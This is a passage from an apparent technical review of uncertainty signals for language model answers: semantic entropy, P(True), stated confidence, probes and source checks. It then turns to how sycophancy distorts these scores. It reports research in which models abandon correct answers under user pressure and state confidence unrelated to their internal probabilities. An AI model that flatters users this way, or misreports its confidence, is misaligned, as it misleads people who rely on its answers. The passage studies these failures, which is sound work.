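Token probabilities show how uncertain a model is about each token as it writes, but they are a weak signal of errors that the model writes fluently. Each probability depends on the tokens before it, so after a wrong name, the details that fit that name can all be probable. A popular falsehood may be probable from the start. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured this on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average log-probability of an answer had an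 AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81 on trivia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, not much better than guessing.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The second family of signals comes from asking the model the same question several times, rather than from the probability of one answer. If the model gives a different answer each time, most of those answers must be wrong, unless the question has several correct answers. The simplest measure is the share of additional answers that exactly match the original. This works when the answer is a number or a letter but fails for sentences, because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement.

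Semantic entropy solves this by comparing meanings. It takes three steps. The system first samples several answers to one prompt. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing, using an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Two answers join the same group only if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, the system computes the entropy of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\ln P(C)$$

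In the simplest version, $P(C)$ is the share of the answers that fall into group $C$.

Suppose a system asks ten times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven answers name the protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, two name KRAS G12D, and one names something else. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$SE = 0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural, and 0.80 nats is about 1.16 bits. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from one:

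$$1 - \frac{0.80}{2.30} \approx 0.65$$

The 0.65 depends on the number of samples, so it isn't a 65% chance of being correct. If the system had sampled a hundred answers and they had split 70, 20 and 10, the entropy would still be 0.80, but the maximum would be $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ and the confidence 0.83. Anyone who changes the number of samples therefore has to recalibrate. The 0.65 also applies to the question as a whole, so the answer that appeared only once gets the same score as the seven that agree. Scoring each answer separately requires another signal, such as the share of the other answers that agree with it, which is six out of nine for each of the seven and zero for the single answer.

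If token probabilities are available, the system can use them instead of counts. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a new random seed can change them. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple arithmetic. They removed some questions' supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to mark as right or wrong.

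Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for the model's own judgement of its answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The version of semantic entropy based on counts did about as well as the one based on probabilities, so the method can also be used with models that return only text.

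Researchers also tested semantic entropy on longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which yielded 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. The researchers sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions. Semantic entropy again separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

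Grouping answers by meaning can wrongly separate compatible answers. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. The method would separate "Queens, New York" from "New York City" for the same reason. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart meanings are, so a disagreement between 1998 and 1 October 1998 raises the score as much as one between 1998 and 1850.

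*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty from how far apart sampled answers are in meaning. The method converts each answer into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, finds the extreme points of the cloud, and measures the volume they enclose. A second measure scores each answer individually by how unusual it is among the others. The paper reports results comparable to or better than earlier methods on short answers, with the clearest gains on medical questions.

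Later tests of semantic entropy have been less favorable than the original one. Kang and colleagues, who used an earlier formula for it, measured an AUROC of about 0.80 on trivia, close to the 2024 result, but only 0.70 and 0.74 on school mathematics and 0.68 on biographies. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the length of the repeated answers alone performed within a few points of semantic entropy. Semantic entropy remains a useful signal that needs no training and works with any model, but it is not a general detector of falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues noted at the outset that it does not help with an error that the model has learned from its training data and repeats every time, because identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

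### The model's judgement of its own answer

A model sometimes rejects an answer it has just produced, and the P(True) method uses this to gauge uncertainty. The developer shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". Phrasing no longer matters much, because the model is choosing between two tokens instead of among all the ways of writing a sentence. Farquhar and colleagues used a stronger version, which first listed ten sampled answers for comparison and included up to 20 worked examples with the right verdicts.

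P(True) performed worse than semantic entropy in their test, but it improved with model size, and they suggested that it might become competitive in very capable models. A later comparison by Kang and colleagues fits that suggestion. On school mathematics, P(True) scored 0.654 and semantic entropy 0.699 with Llama 3 8B, but with GPT-4o-mini P(True) scored 0.833 and semantic entropy 0.735. On trivia, P(True) scored lower than semantic entropy with both models, so its advantage may be limited to problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

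If the interface returns only text, a developer using a model as a judge has to rely on its stated verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan asked models to judge answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and scored these verdicts 1, 0 and 0.5. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the better of their two judges had an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for normalised semantic entropy. Because only three scores are possible, a judge that approves almost every answer gives almost all of them the same score. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models or other instructions might do better.

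Self-judgement can expose an error that the model would rate as wrong on a second look, even one it makes consistently, but not a misconception that leads the model both to give a wrong answer and to rate it as correct. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### Stated confidence

The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, as a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "moderately confident". This works through any chat interface and usually adds a few tokens. But the model generates this rating the way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties the rating to the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

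*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models state with the probability they assign to their answers. It tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen answer was 0.48 when both were averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, but it averaged only 0.135 at the level of individual questions. That accounts for about 2% of the variation, so the rating is almost no help in identifying which answers had a low probability.

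Much of the trouble is that smaller models tended to state a confidence of 8 or 10 whatever the question, and scores that hardly vary are little use for ranking answers. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, did not help. The tuned models had a slightly higher correlation (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference could be chance, and their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191).

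Changing the wording of the prompt did not help much either. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal probability. Telling the model to base its rating on its internal probabilities made no significant difference. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports better results from a system prompt telling the model it is good at judging its own knowledge, and from rewarding such judgement during training. The two findings concern different prompts and measures, and together they suggest that developers should test a prompt before relying on it.

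Stated confidence can disagree with the internal probability and still be useful if it predicts correctness, since the internal probability is not ground truth either. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.836 on trivia and 0.717 on biographies, both better than semantic entropy, but only 0.652 on school mathematics. For the more recent models that Hayes and colleagues tested, stated confidence was not much better than guessing at predicting correctness.

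Even a weak ranking can be useful. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from the small model GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by a three-level confidence phrase raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

Stated confidence is much less dependable as a probability, especially when the questions are hard. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on difficult questions it was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probability for the same answers. On easier benchmarks, the two signals were about equally well calibrated. Calibration can also vary by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on similar multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, stated confidence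 and token probability had about the same expected calibration error (ECE). In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Both errors are very large, and a developer who had tested only in English would not have expected them.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability was the better signal. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probability was better for less common questions. The paper shows that the better signal can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same, which may explain some of the disagreement.

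Stated confidence may be a weak signal because the model has the relevant information but fails to express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) draws this conclusion from several recent studies. In one, Miao and Ungar found that a model's activations encode a signal related to calibration and the confidence it is about to state, in directions at right angles to each other. If this explanation is right, training might connect that signal to the stated confidence.

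A model trained to predict its own correctness may learn to predict its consistency instead. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. In other subjects they followed consistency, meaning how concentrated a model's answers would be over many samples. Outside its training area, then, trained confidence behaves like an estimate of agreement that takes little computation, and like agreement itself, it misses errors that the model repeats.

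### Readings of internal activations

As it processes text, a model represents every token at every layer as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is correct. The usual form is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and the developer fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to graded answers. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Platt scaling, but with thousands of inputs instead of one. Running the probe costs almost nothing once someone has trained it.

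Probes on a model's activations improve on token probability most where token probability is least informative. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the last token, or on an average over several tokens. On TruthfulQA, where token probability performed close to chance, the averaged version had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.76. On trivia, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.82, practically the same as that of token probability. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about misconceptions that the output probabilities lack.

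It is less clear how well that information generalizes to new questions. A classifier with thousands of inputs can easily learn which topics the model is bad at instead of how to recognize an error. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested lost accuracy when they trained it on one set of questions and applied it to another. A probe also needs graded answers from every setting where it will be used, and a new set whenever the developer replaces the model, because the new model's activations have different meanings.

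Some methods avoid the need for grading. Semantic entropy probes learn to predict from the activations how widely repeated answers would spread, so the training data come from the model itself. The probe then estimates semantic entropy from a single answer, although it cannot see errors to which semantic entropy is blind. Another method measures how far the activations for a question lie from those for the training questions, as a sign of unfamiliar ground:

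$$(h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the training activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, so a deviation counts more in a direction where the training activations vary little.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a useful measure of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues tested a method based on attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 0.523 on trivia and 0.503 on mathematics, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

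### Checks against a source

The remaining family of signals comes from comparing the answer with a document, whereas all the signals so far come from the model that gave the answer. If a user has supplied a document, an entailment model can estimate the probability that the document supports each statement in the answer. If there is no document, the system can search for one and run the same check. The method works on text from any source, but it needs a separate judgement for each statement, and searching adds a noticeable delay.

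Developers with more access can also measure whether the model used the document, for example by computing each token's probability with and without the document in the prompt. If a date is probable only with the document, it presumably came from the document. If its probability is the same either way, it more likely came from the model's training.

The advantage of an outside source is that it can expose a confident, consistent error, but only if the source is correct. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, warn that an answer may pass a comparison with a supplied text merely by imitating its wording, and that internet checks may introduce false information. In the only such comparison that Kang and colleagues report, on trivia, a check based on Google searches had an AUROC of 0.672 for Llama 3 8B and 0.779 for GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy, which requires no outside source,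 did better with both models.

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the supplied text is wrong by having GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages for two sets of questions to support plausible wrong answers. Models now often got questions wrong that they had mostly answered correctly on their own, and their token-level uncertainty stayed low or even fell. An entailment check would not have caught these errors, because the passages supported the wrong answers.

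### Which signals a developer can get

Kang and colleagues ran methods from all six families on the same questions, which makes their results the easiest to compare. The figures are AUROCs. The token probability row shows results for a version that needs no training and gives more weight to tokens that matter to the answer.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, biographies | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, biographies |
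|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.655 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| Activation probe | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Search check | 0.672 | – | – | 0.779 | – | – |

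The ranking of the signals changes from column to column. The probe leads by a wide margin on the two tasks with short answers but comes last on biographies. Every signal is mediocre on biographies, the task most like the long answers people ask for in practice. Both models are well behind current ones, so the gaps between signals may have changed. Even so, a designer can hardly assume that one signal will be best for every use.

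There are no probe results for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI does not give customers access to the model's activations. The choice of signal often depends first on this kind of access, and then on accuracy.

| Signal | What the developer needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement, including semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers, often 5 to 15, and comparisons among them |
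| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Activation probe | The model's weights, on the developer's own machines | Almost none after training |
| Source check | Text and a source | One judgement per statement, and perhaps a search |

Anyone with a chat interface can therefore use agreement, stated confidence, source checks and a verdict in words from the same model or another one. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. Bouchard and Chauhan wrote in 2025 that many interfaces withhold them. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) says that closed models frequently return them, along with the few most probable alternatives at each step, which is enough to estimate the entropy of that step. Both can be true because practice differs between companies and changes over time. GPT-4 did not offer token probabilities when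 Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time they published. Even when a provider returns them, the software a developer uses to reach the model may drop them, as Bouchard and colleagues point out.

Sampling takes most of the computation. Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, although the system can request them in parallel. Comparing the answers adds more. If all ten answers in a semantic entropy calculation differ, the entailment model has to compare 45 pairs in both directions, which requires 90 judgements. That much computation may be reasonable for a medical report but excessive for a casual question. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against the slower entailment-based measures where users expect an immediate reply.

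### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and this changes what several of the signals mean. By the time the model writes its conclusion, the reasoning has usually settled it, so the tokens of the answer have probabilities close to 1. Those probabilities are conditional on one particular chain of reasoning $r$. The chance that the model would give answer $a$ to question $x$ takes in every chain it might have written:

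$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid r, x)$$

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, and six runs end in answer A and four in answer B, each with a final probability of 0.99. Any single run gives a probability of 0.99 for its own answer, but over all ten runs, A has a probability of about 0.6. Kang and colleagues describe an attempt to approximate the sum over all possible reasoning chains from a single run, by using attention to trace which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on most.

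Sampling avoids the problem if the system repeats the reasoning for each sample and not just the answer, but this takes a lot of computation. If the reasoning takes 5,000 tokens and the answer 50, ten samples take 50,500 tokens.

A model's stated confidence may be more informative when the model reasons before answering. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model. When it answered first and then stated its confidence, it was regularly overconfident, while semantic entropy remained reliable. When they forced it to reason at length before answering, its stated confidence became much more informative, even on simple factual questions that would not normally need reasoning. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning helps because it lets the model explore several possible answers, much as repeated sampling does for semantic entropy. The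 evidence comes from one model, and longer reasoning could also lead a model to a wrong answer.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 leading models to see whether a model that is more confident than another on a question also does better on it. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed, which suggests that the models were mostly judging how hard a question looks in general. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the researchers found that reasoning models were working out the problem before stating their confidence. This is legitimate when scoring a finished answer, and amounts to a second attempt at the question, but the confidence rating can then take as much computation as the answer itself.

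## Sycophancy as part of the score

Every signal computed from a model's own output depends on the prompt, which may contain the user's opinion. Suppose a model answers a factual question ten times, giving the correct answer seven times and the same wrong answer three times. The user then suggests that wrong answer, and nine of ten new samples repeat it. The suggestion has raised agreement from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowered semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.33 nats, but accuracy has dropped from 70% to 10%. Token probabilities can mislead in the same way because they also depend on the suggestion.

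*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports such a shift. Researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B whether someone was in the wrong for not tipping when picking up food. It said no in 14 of 15 samples across three neutral wordings. When the user added that they thought the person was in the wrong, it said yes in four of five. Neither answer is a factual error, but ten samples drawn after the user gave that opinion would have looked like a settled view.

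The Berkeley proposal calls for translating sycophancy into uncertainty but does not specify how. A developer could add a separate sycophancy term, recalibrate the score according to what the user said, or compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the user suggests nothing. Any of these designs should avoid counting one error twice or penalising a model for accepting a good correction.

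### A separate sycophancy term

The simplest design adds a penalty to the uncertainty $u$ that the other signals give:

$$u' = u + \lambda s$$

Here $s$ measures sycophancy and $\lambda$ is its weight. The trouble starts with the choice of $s$, because many measures of sycophancy describe a whole model. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, with 32 prompts per claim that ranged from sceptical to credulous. Two other models judged how probable the claim seemed according to the user's prompt ($v$) and according to the response ($c$). For each claim the researchers then fitted a line:

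$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = a + b\,\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The Pander Score is the average slope $b$ times 100. At a score of 28, when a user's apparent belief rises from 50% to 90%, the model's expressed belief rises from 50% to about 65%. The researchers dropped prompts that contained new evidence, so the slope should reflect only deference.

In August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at +7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at +16. Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim, with Claude Fable 5 rising to +19 and GLM-5.2 to +70. The choice of judge models affects the exact values considerably but hardly changes the ranking.

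The Pander Score rates a whole model, so it cannot show in which answers the model gave in to the user. A term for individual outputs would have to depend on the exchange itself, for example by adding a penalty whenever the model drops its own answer for the user's.

The penalty for yielding to pushback partly counts the same weakness twice. Models give way more easily when they are unsure, and the score already penalizes spread among sampled answers. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first measured the uncertainty of seven models by sampling their answers to multiple-choice questions 50 to 100 times. Each model then chose an answer, was offered a new, wrong option, and was asked to keep its choice or switch. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time on average when all the earlier samples had agreed, and 37.6% when they had not. For GPT-5.4,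 the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%.

But the overlap is far from complete. On medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 switched 16.6% of the time when its samples had agreed and 18.1% when they had not, so the spread barely predicted switching on that task. Guo and colleagues call switching after full agreement "pure sycophancy". That label is debatable, because the standard prompt only asked the model to consider another option, without expressing an opinion. Models generally switched more often when the prompt attributed the option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

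All the new options in that experiment were wrong, so it cannot show how a penalty would affect good corrections. *CausalT5k* (2026) measured changes in both directions on 304 causal reasoning cases. Under pressure, GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers and fixed 64.9% of its wrong ones. The older GPT-3.5 abandoned 20.7% and fixed all of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 61.8% to 87.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fixed all its wrong answers, but it had only about ten, and it abandoned 75.2% of its correct ones. These rates imply that about 75% of GPT-3.5's changes were improvements, compared with 42% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fixed penalty for changing an answer would therefore be roughly right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and badly wrong for GPT-3.5. The separate term does poorly on both conditions unless someone fits its weight to graded answers, which is a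 form of recalibration.

### Recalibration that depends on the user

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a recalibration of this kind, called SyRoUP. It extends Platt scaling with terms for what the user did:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha z + \gamma_1^{\top}\mathbf{u} + z\,\gamma_2^{\top}\mathbf{u} + \beta$$

Here $z$ is the raw signal, $c'$ is the recalibrated confidence, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a list of four numbers that records what the user did. The possibilities are no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, a suggestion with low confidence and a suggestion with high confidence. The entry that applies is 1 and the others are 0. For a user of type $k$, the formula therefore reduces to

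$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = (\alpha + \gamma_{2,k})\,z + (\beta + \gamma_{1,k})$$

Each type of user gets a separate Platt curve, much as a developer might fit one rule per topic. Suppose the raw signal is a confidence of 0.9, which is 2.2 in log-odds, and ordinary Platt scaling would leave it unchanged. If $\gamma_{1,k}$ is −2 for confident suggestions and $\gamma_{2,k}$ is zero, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the confidence to 0.55.

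Simulated users made each suggestion by writing "I think the answer is" followed by an option, sometimes adding that they were about 20% or 80% sure. The researchers ran every question once with a correct suggestion and once with a random wrong one, then discarded some of the results to imitate groups of users who were right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time. They used 3,900 reasoning and knowledge questions and 800 questions about how an unfinished conversation would turn out, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would end up satisfied. They tested five models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and the signals were token probability and stated confidence.

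Users' suggestions strongly influenced the models' answers. When every suggestion was wrong, accuracy on conversation forecasting fell by 21 points for Qwen2 72B and by 45 points, from 62% to 17%, for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 7 to 20 points on the other questions. When every suggestion was right, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 points on forecasting and by 20 to 30 points on the other questions.

To compare SyRoUP with ordinary Platt scaling, the researchers used the Brier skill score:

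$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar{y} - y_i)^2}$$

It is 0 for a score no better than giving every answer the average accuracy $\bar{y}$, and 100% for a perfect one. The results for token probability, in percent, were:

| Correct suggestions | Question answering, Platt | Question answering, SyRoUP | Forecasting, Platt | Forecasting, SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
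| 25% | 4.7 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 7.3 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 13.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

SyRoUP did better in every row, although even its best result leaves 87% of the variation in correctness unexplained. Its advantage also depends on users' stated confidence tracking how often they are right. With token probability as the signal, SyRoUP raised the skill score on forecasting from −0.6% to 5.0% when simulated users were right as often as they said they would be. When users were right half the time regardless of the confidence they stated, that gain nearly disappeared, and SyRoUP did slightly worse than ordinary Platt scaling if the signal was the model's stated confidence.

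Much of the improvement seems to come from learning how reliable the users are. On question answering, the models averaged 57% correct without a suggestion and 74% when three quarters of the suggestions were right. If half the prompts contain a suggestion, simply assigning each half its average accuracy would give a skill score of about 3%, a large part of the rise from 2.6% to 7.3%. This information is legitimate, but it describes the users as a group. SyRoUP's categories record whether the user made a suggestion, but not whether the answer agrees with it. If the raw signals are equal, an answer that contradicts a wrong suggestion gets the same confidence as one that repeats it. A developer could fix this by fitting separate curves for answers that match the suggestion and answers that don't.

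Contrary to the hypothetical example at the start of this section, uncertainty estimates often became more accurate after users made suggestions. When every forecasting suggestion was wrong and the recalibration was refitted, the Brier score for token probability improved from 0.286 to 0.186. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Sicilia and colleagues explain that sycophancy makes correctness more uniform and so easier to predict. A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy $p$ has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.246 at the models' average accuracy of 56% without suggestions and 0.162 at their average of 20% with wrong ones. Assigning every answer the same low confidence would therefore achieve most of the improvement, which supports their explanation. The gain was smallest when users were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as they usually are outside a laboratory.

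SyRoUP handles double counting well because it fits all its weights together, so a suggestion changes the confidence only as much as it helps predict correctness. Its treatment of good corrections depends on whose suggestions are in the graded set. A curve fitted to suggestions from doctors who are usually right will raise the confidence of answers that follow a doctor's suggestion. It would be dangerous to use that curve on patients' suggestions. A curve fitted to patients' suggestions would lower the confidence of an answer that follows a doctor's good correction.

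The curve is also specific to the model. The SyRoUP experiments used models from 2024, and the Pander Scores suggest that current models vary widely. Claude Fable 5 may need almost no adjustment for opinions in conversation but a substantial adjustment for assumptions in instructions, while GLM-5.2 probably needs a large adjustment for both. Recalibration may not remove the whole problem. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained toward sycophancy kept some structured miscalibration after it was recalibrated.

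### Comparison with the suggestion removed

Asking the question again without the user's suggestion can directly show whether the suggestion changed the answer. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy by this comparison, so agreeing with the user is not sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer anyway. To use the comparison in a score, the system would take the answer it is about to show and count how often the model gives that answer without the suggestion. In the hypothetical example, the wrong answer's share falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which is a much better warning that the answer may be wrong. Ten samples without the suggestion take no more computation than ten with it, but the system also has to find and remove the suggestion.

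Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to ignore the user's view fails and sometimes backfires, so it can't replace the second prompt. Their most detailed figures are for decisions about people, made with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. GPT-4.1's answers with these details differed from its answers without them by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. Telling it to ignore the details increased the difference to 4.64, and telling it to imagine not knowing them increased it to 9.24. Giving the model the answer of a copy that had seen only the prompt with the biasing information removed worked much better and sharply reduced sycophancy, although the model sometimes overrode the copy's answer and sided with the user.

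Reading the model's explanation is no substitute either. In the SyRoUP experiments, only 1.5% of the explanations that people examined mentioned the user's suggestion.

The edited prompt needs checking because the model that edits it may leave clues in it. When GPT-4.1 rewrote prompts for a copy of itself after being told to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them. Neutral wording can also influence the answer, so the Qwen test used three neutral versions and kept only cases in which all three produced the same stable answer.

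Some requests depend on the doubtful claim, so it can't be removed. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who states that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. Without that claim, there is no report to write. A system could ask the model separately whether the symptoms show a serious risk, but this would test the claim, not the finished report. The comparison is hardest to make when models are following instructions, which is also when they defer most.

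The comparison avoids double counting if the share without the suggestion replaces the share with it, but not if the score uses both along with a penalty for the difference. A more serious weakness is that the score can mark good corrections as doubtful. If the model usually gets a question wrong and the user supplies the right answer with a convincing reason, the corrected answer will rarely appear among the samples without the suggestion. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the answer given without pressure as an anchor for measuring change, not as the truth.

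### Separating pressure from evidence

The remedy is to remove the pressure and keep the evidence. Mohsin and colleagues define the two requirements formally. Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the evidence supplied with it, $C'$ evidence for the opposite conclusion and $P$ an expression of pressure, such as a claim to authority. A model is independent of pressure if adding $P$ does not change the distribution of its answers, and responsive to evidence if changing $C$ to $C'$ does:

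$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q), \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q)$$

One definition of sycophancy includes both ignoring good evidence and giving in to pressure from the user. Under this definition, a user who explains how a drug moves through the body is supplying evidence, while one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. It is better to score the two failures separately, since a model that sticks to its first answer despite good evidence is making a different mistake from one that flatters the user.

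*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) measures the effects of evidence and pressure by testing a model under all four combinations of the two. Suppose the model puts the chance that a patient needs antibiotics at 40% with neither, 55% with pressure alone, 70% with evidence alone and 80% with both. Pressure adds 15 points without the evidence and 10 with it, an average of 12.5. Evidence adds 30 points without the pressure and 25 with it, an average of 27.5. The right baseline for the final 80% is the 70% with evidence alone, because a comparison with the original 40% would penalise the model for responding to the evidence.

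Guo and Cui tested this on 36 scenarios with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Broad differences between the models could change with the control prompts, sampling settings or required response format, so one measurement can't establish how sycophantic a model is. They also found that instructions to resist pressure sometimes pushed models away from the user's opinion. A signal that counts only how often a model sides with the user would reward this contrariness, even though the user's opinion still determines the answer.

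A user's opinion can be evidence as well as pressure, even when it comes without reasons. If a mechanic thinks the problem is the alternator, that diagnosis becomes more likely. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore also attributes the same opinion to a third party, and measures sycophancy as the extra shift when the opinion is the user's. Averaged over predictions about conversations and judgements of moral and cultural acceptability, GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 in log-odds towards the user's opinion and by 0.32 towards a third party's. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 0.55 towards the user's opinion and slightly away from a third party's. Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion would count the full shift as sycophancy in both models, though most of GPT-4o-mini's looks like ordinary deference to what people say.

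Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the shifts made the models less rational, meaning further from what Bayes' rule implies given the model's own probabilities. When GPT-4o-mini had already overreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion increased its error by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and when it had underreacted, the opinion reduced the error by about the same amount. They point out that this improvement is accidental, but a score has to predict whether the answer is correct, and sycophancy can push a model toward a correct answer.

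### The wording of a suggestion

The strength of the effect depends on how the user phrases the suggestion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Dubois and colleagues found substantial differences between questions and assertions. It also reports that Laban and colleagues found that simply asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of classifications across ten models. That question suggests no alternative answer, so a system that checks only for suggestions would miss it.

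Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the search for a neutral prompt by using pairs of opposite ones. They compare how often a model gives a particular answer when the user leans toward it and when the user leans away:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge toward}) + \tau}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge away}) + \tau}$$

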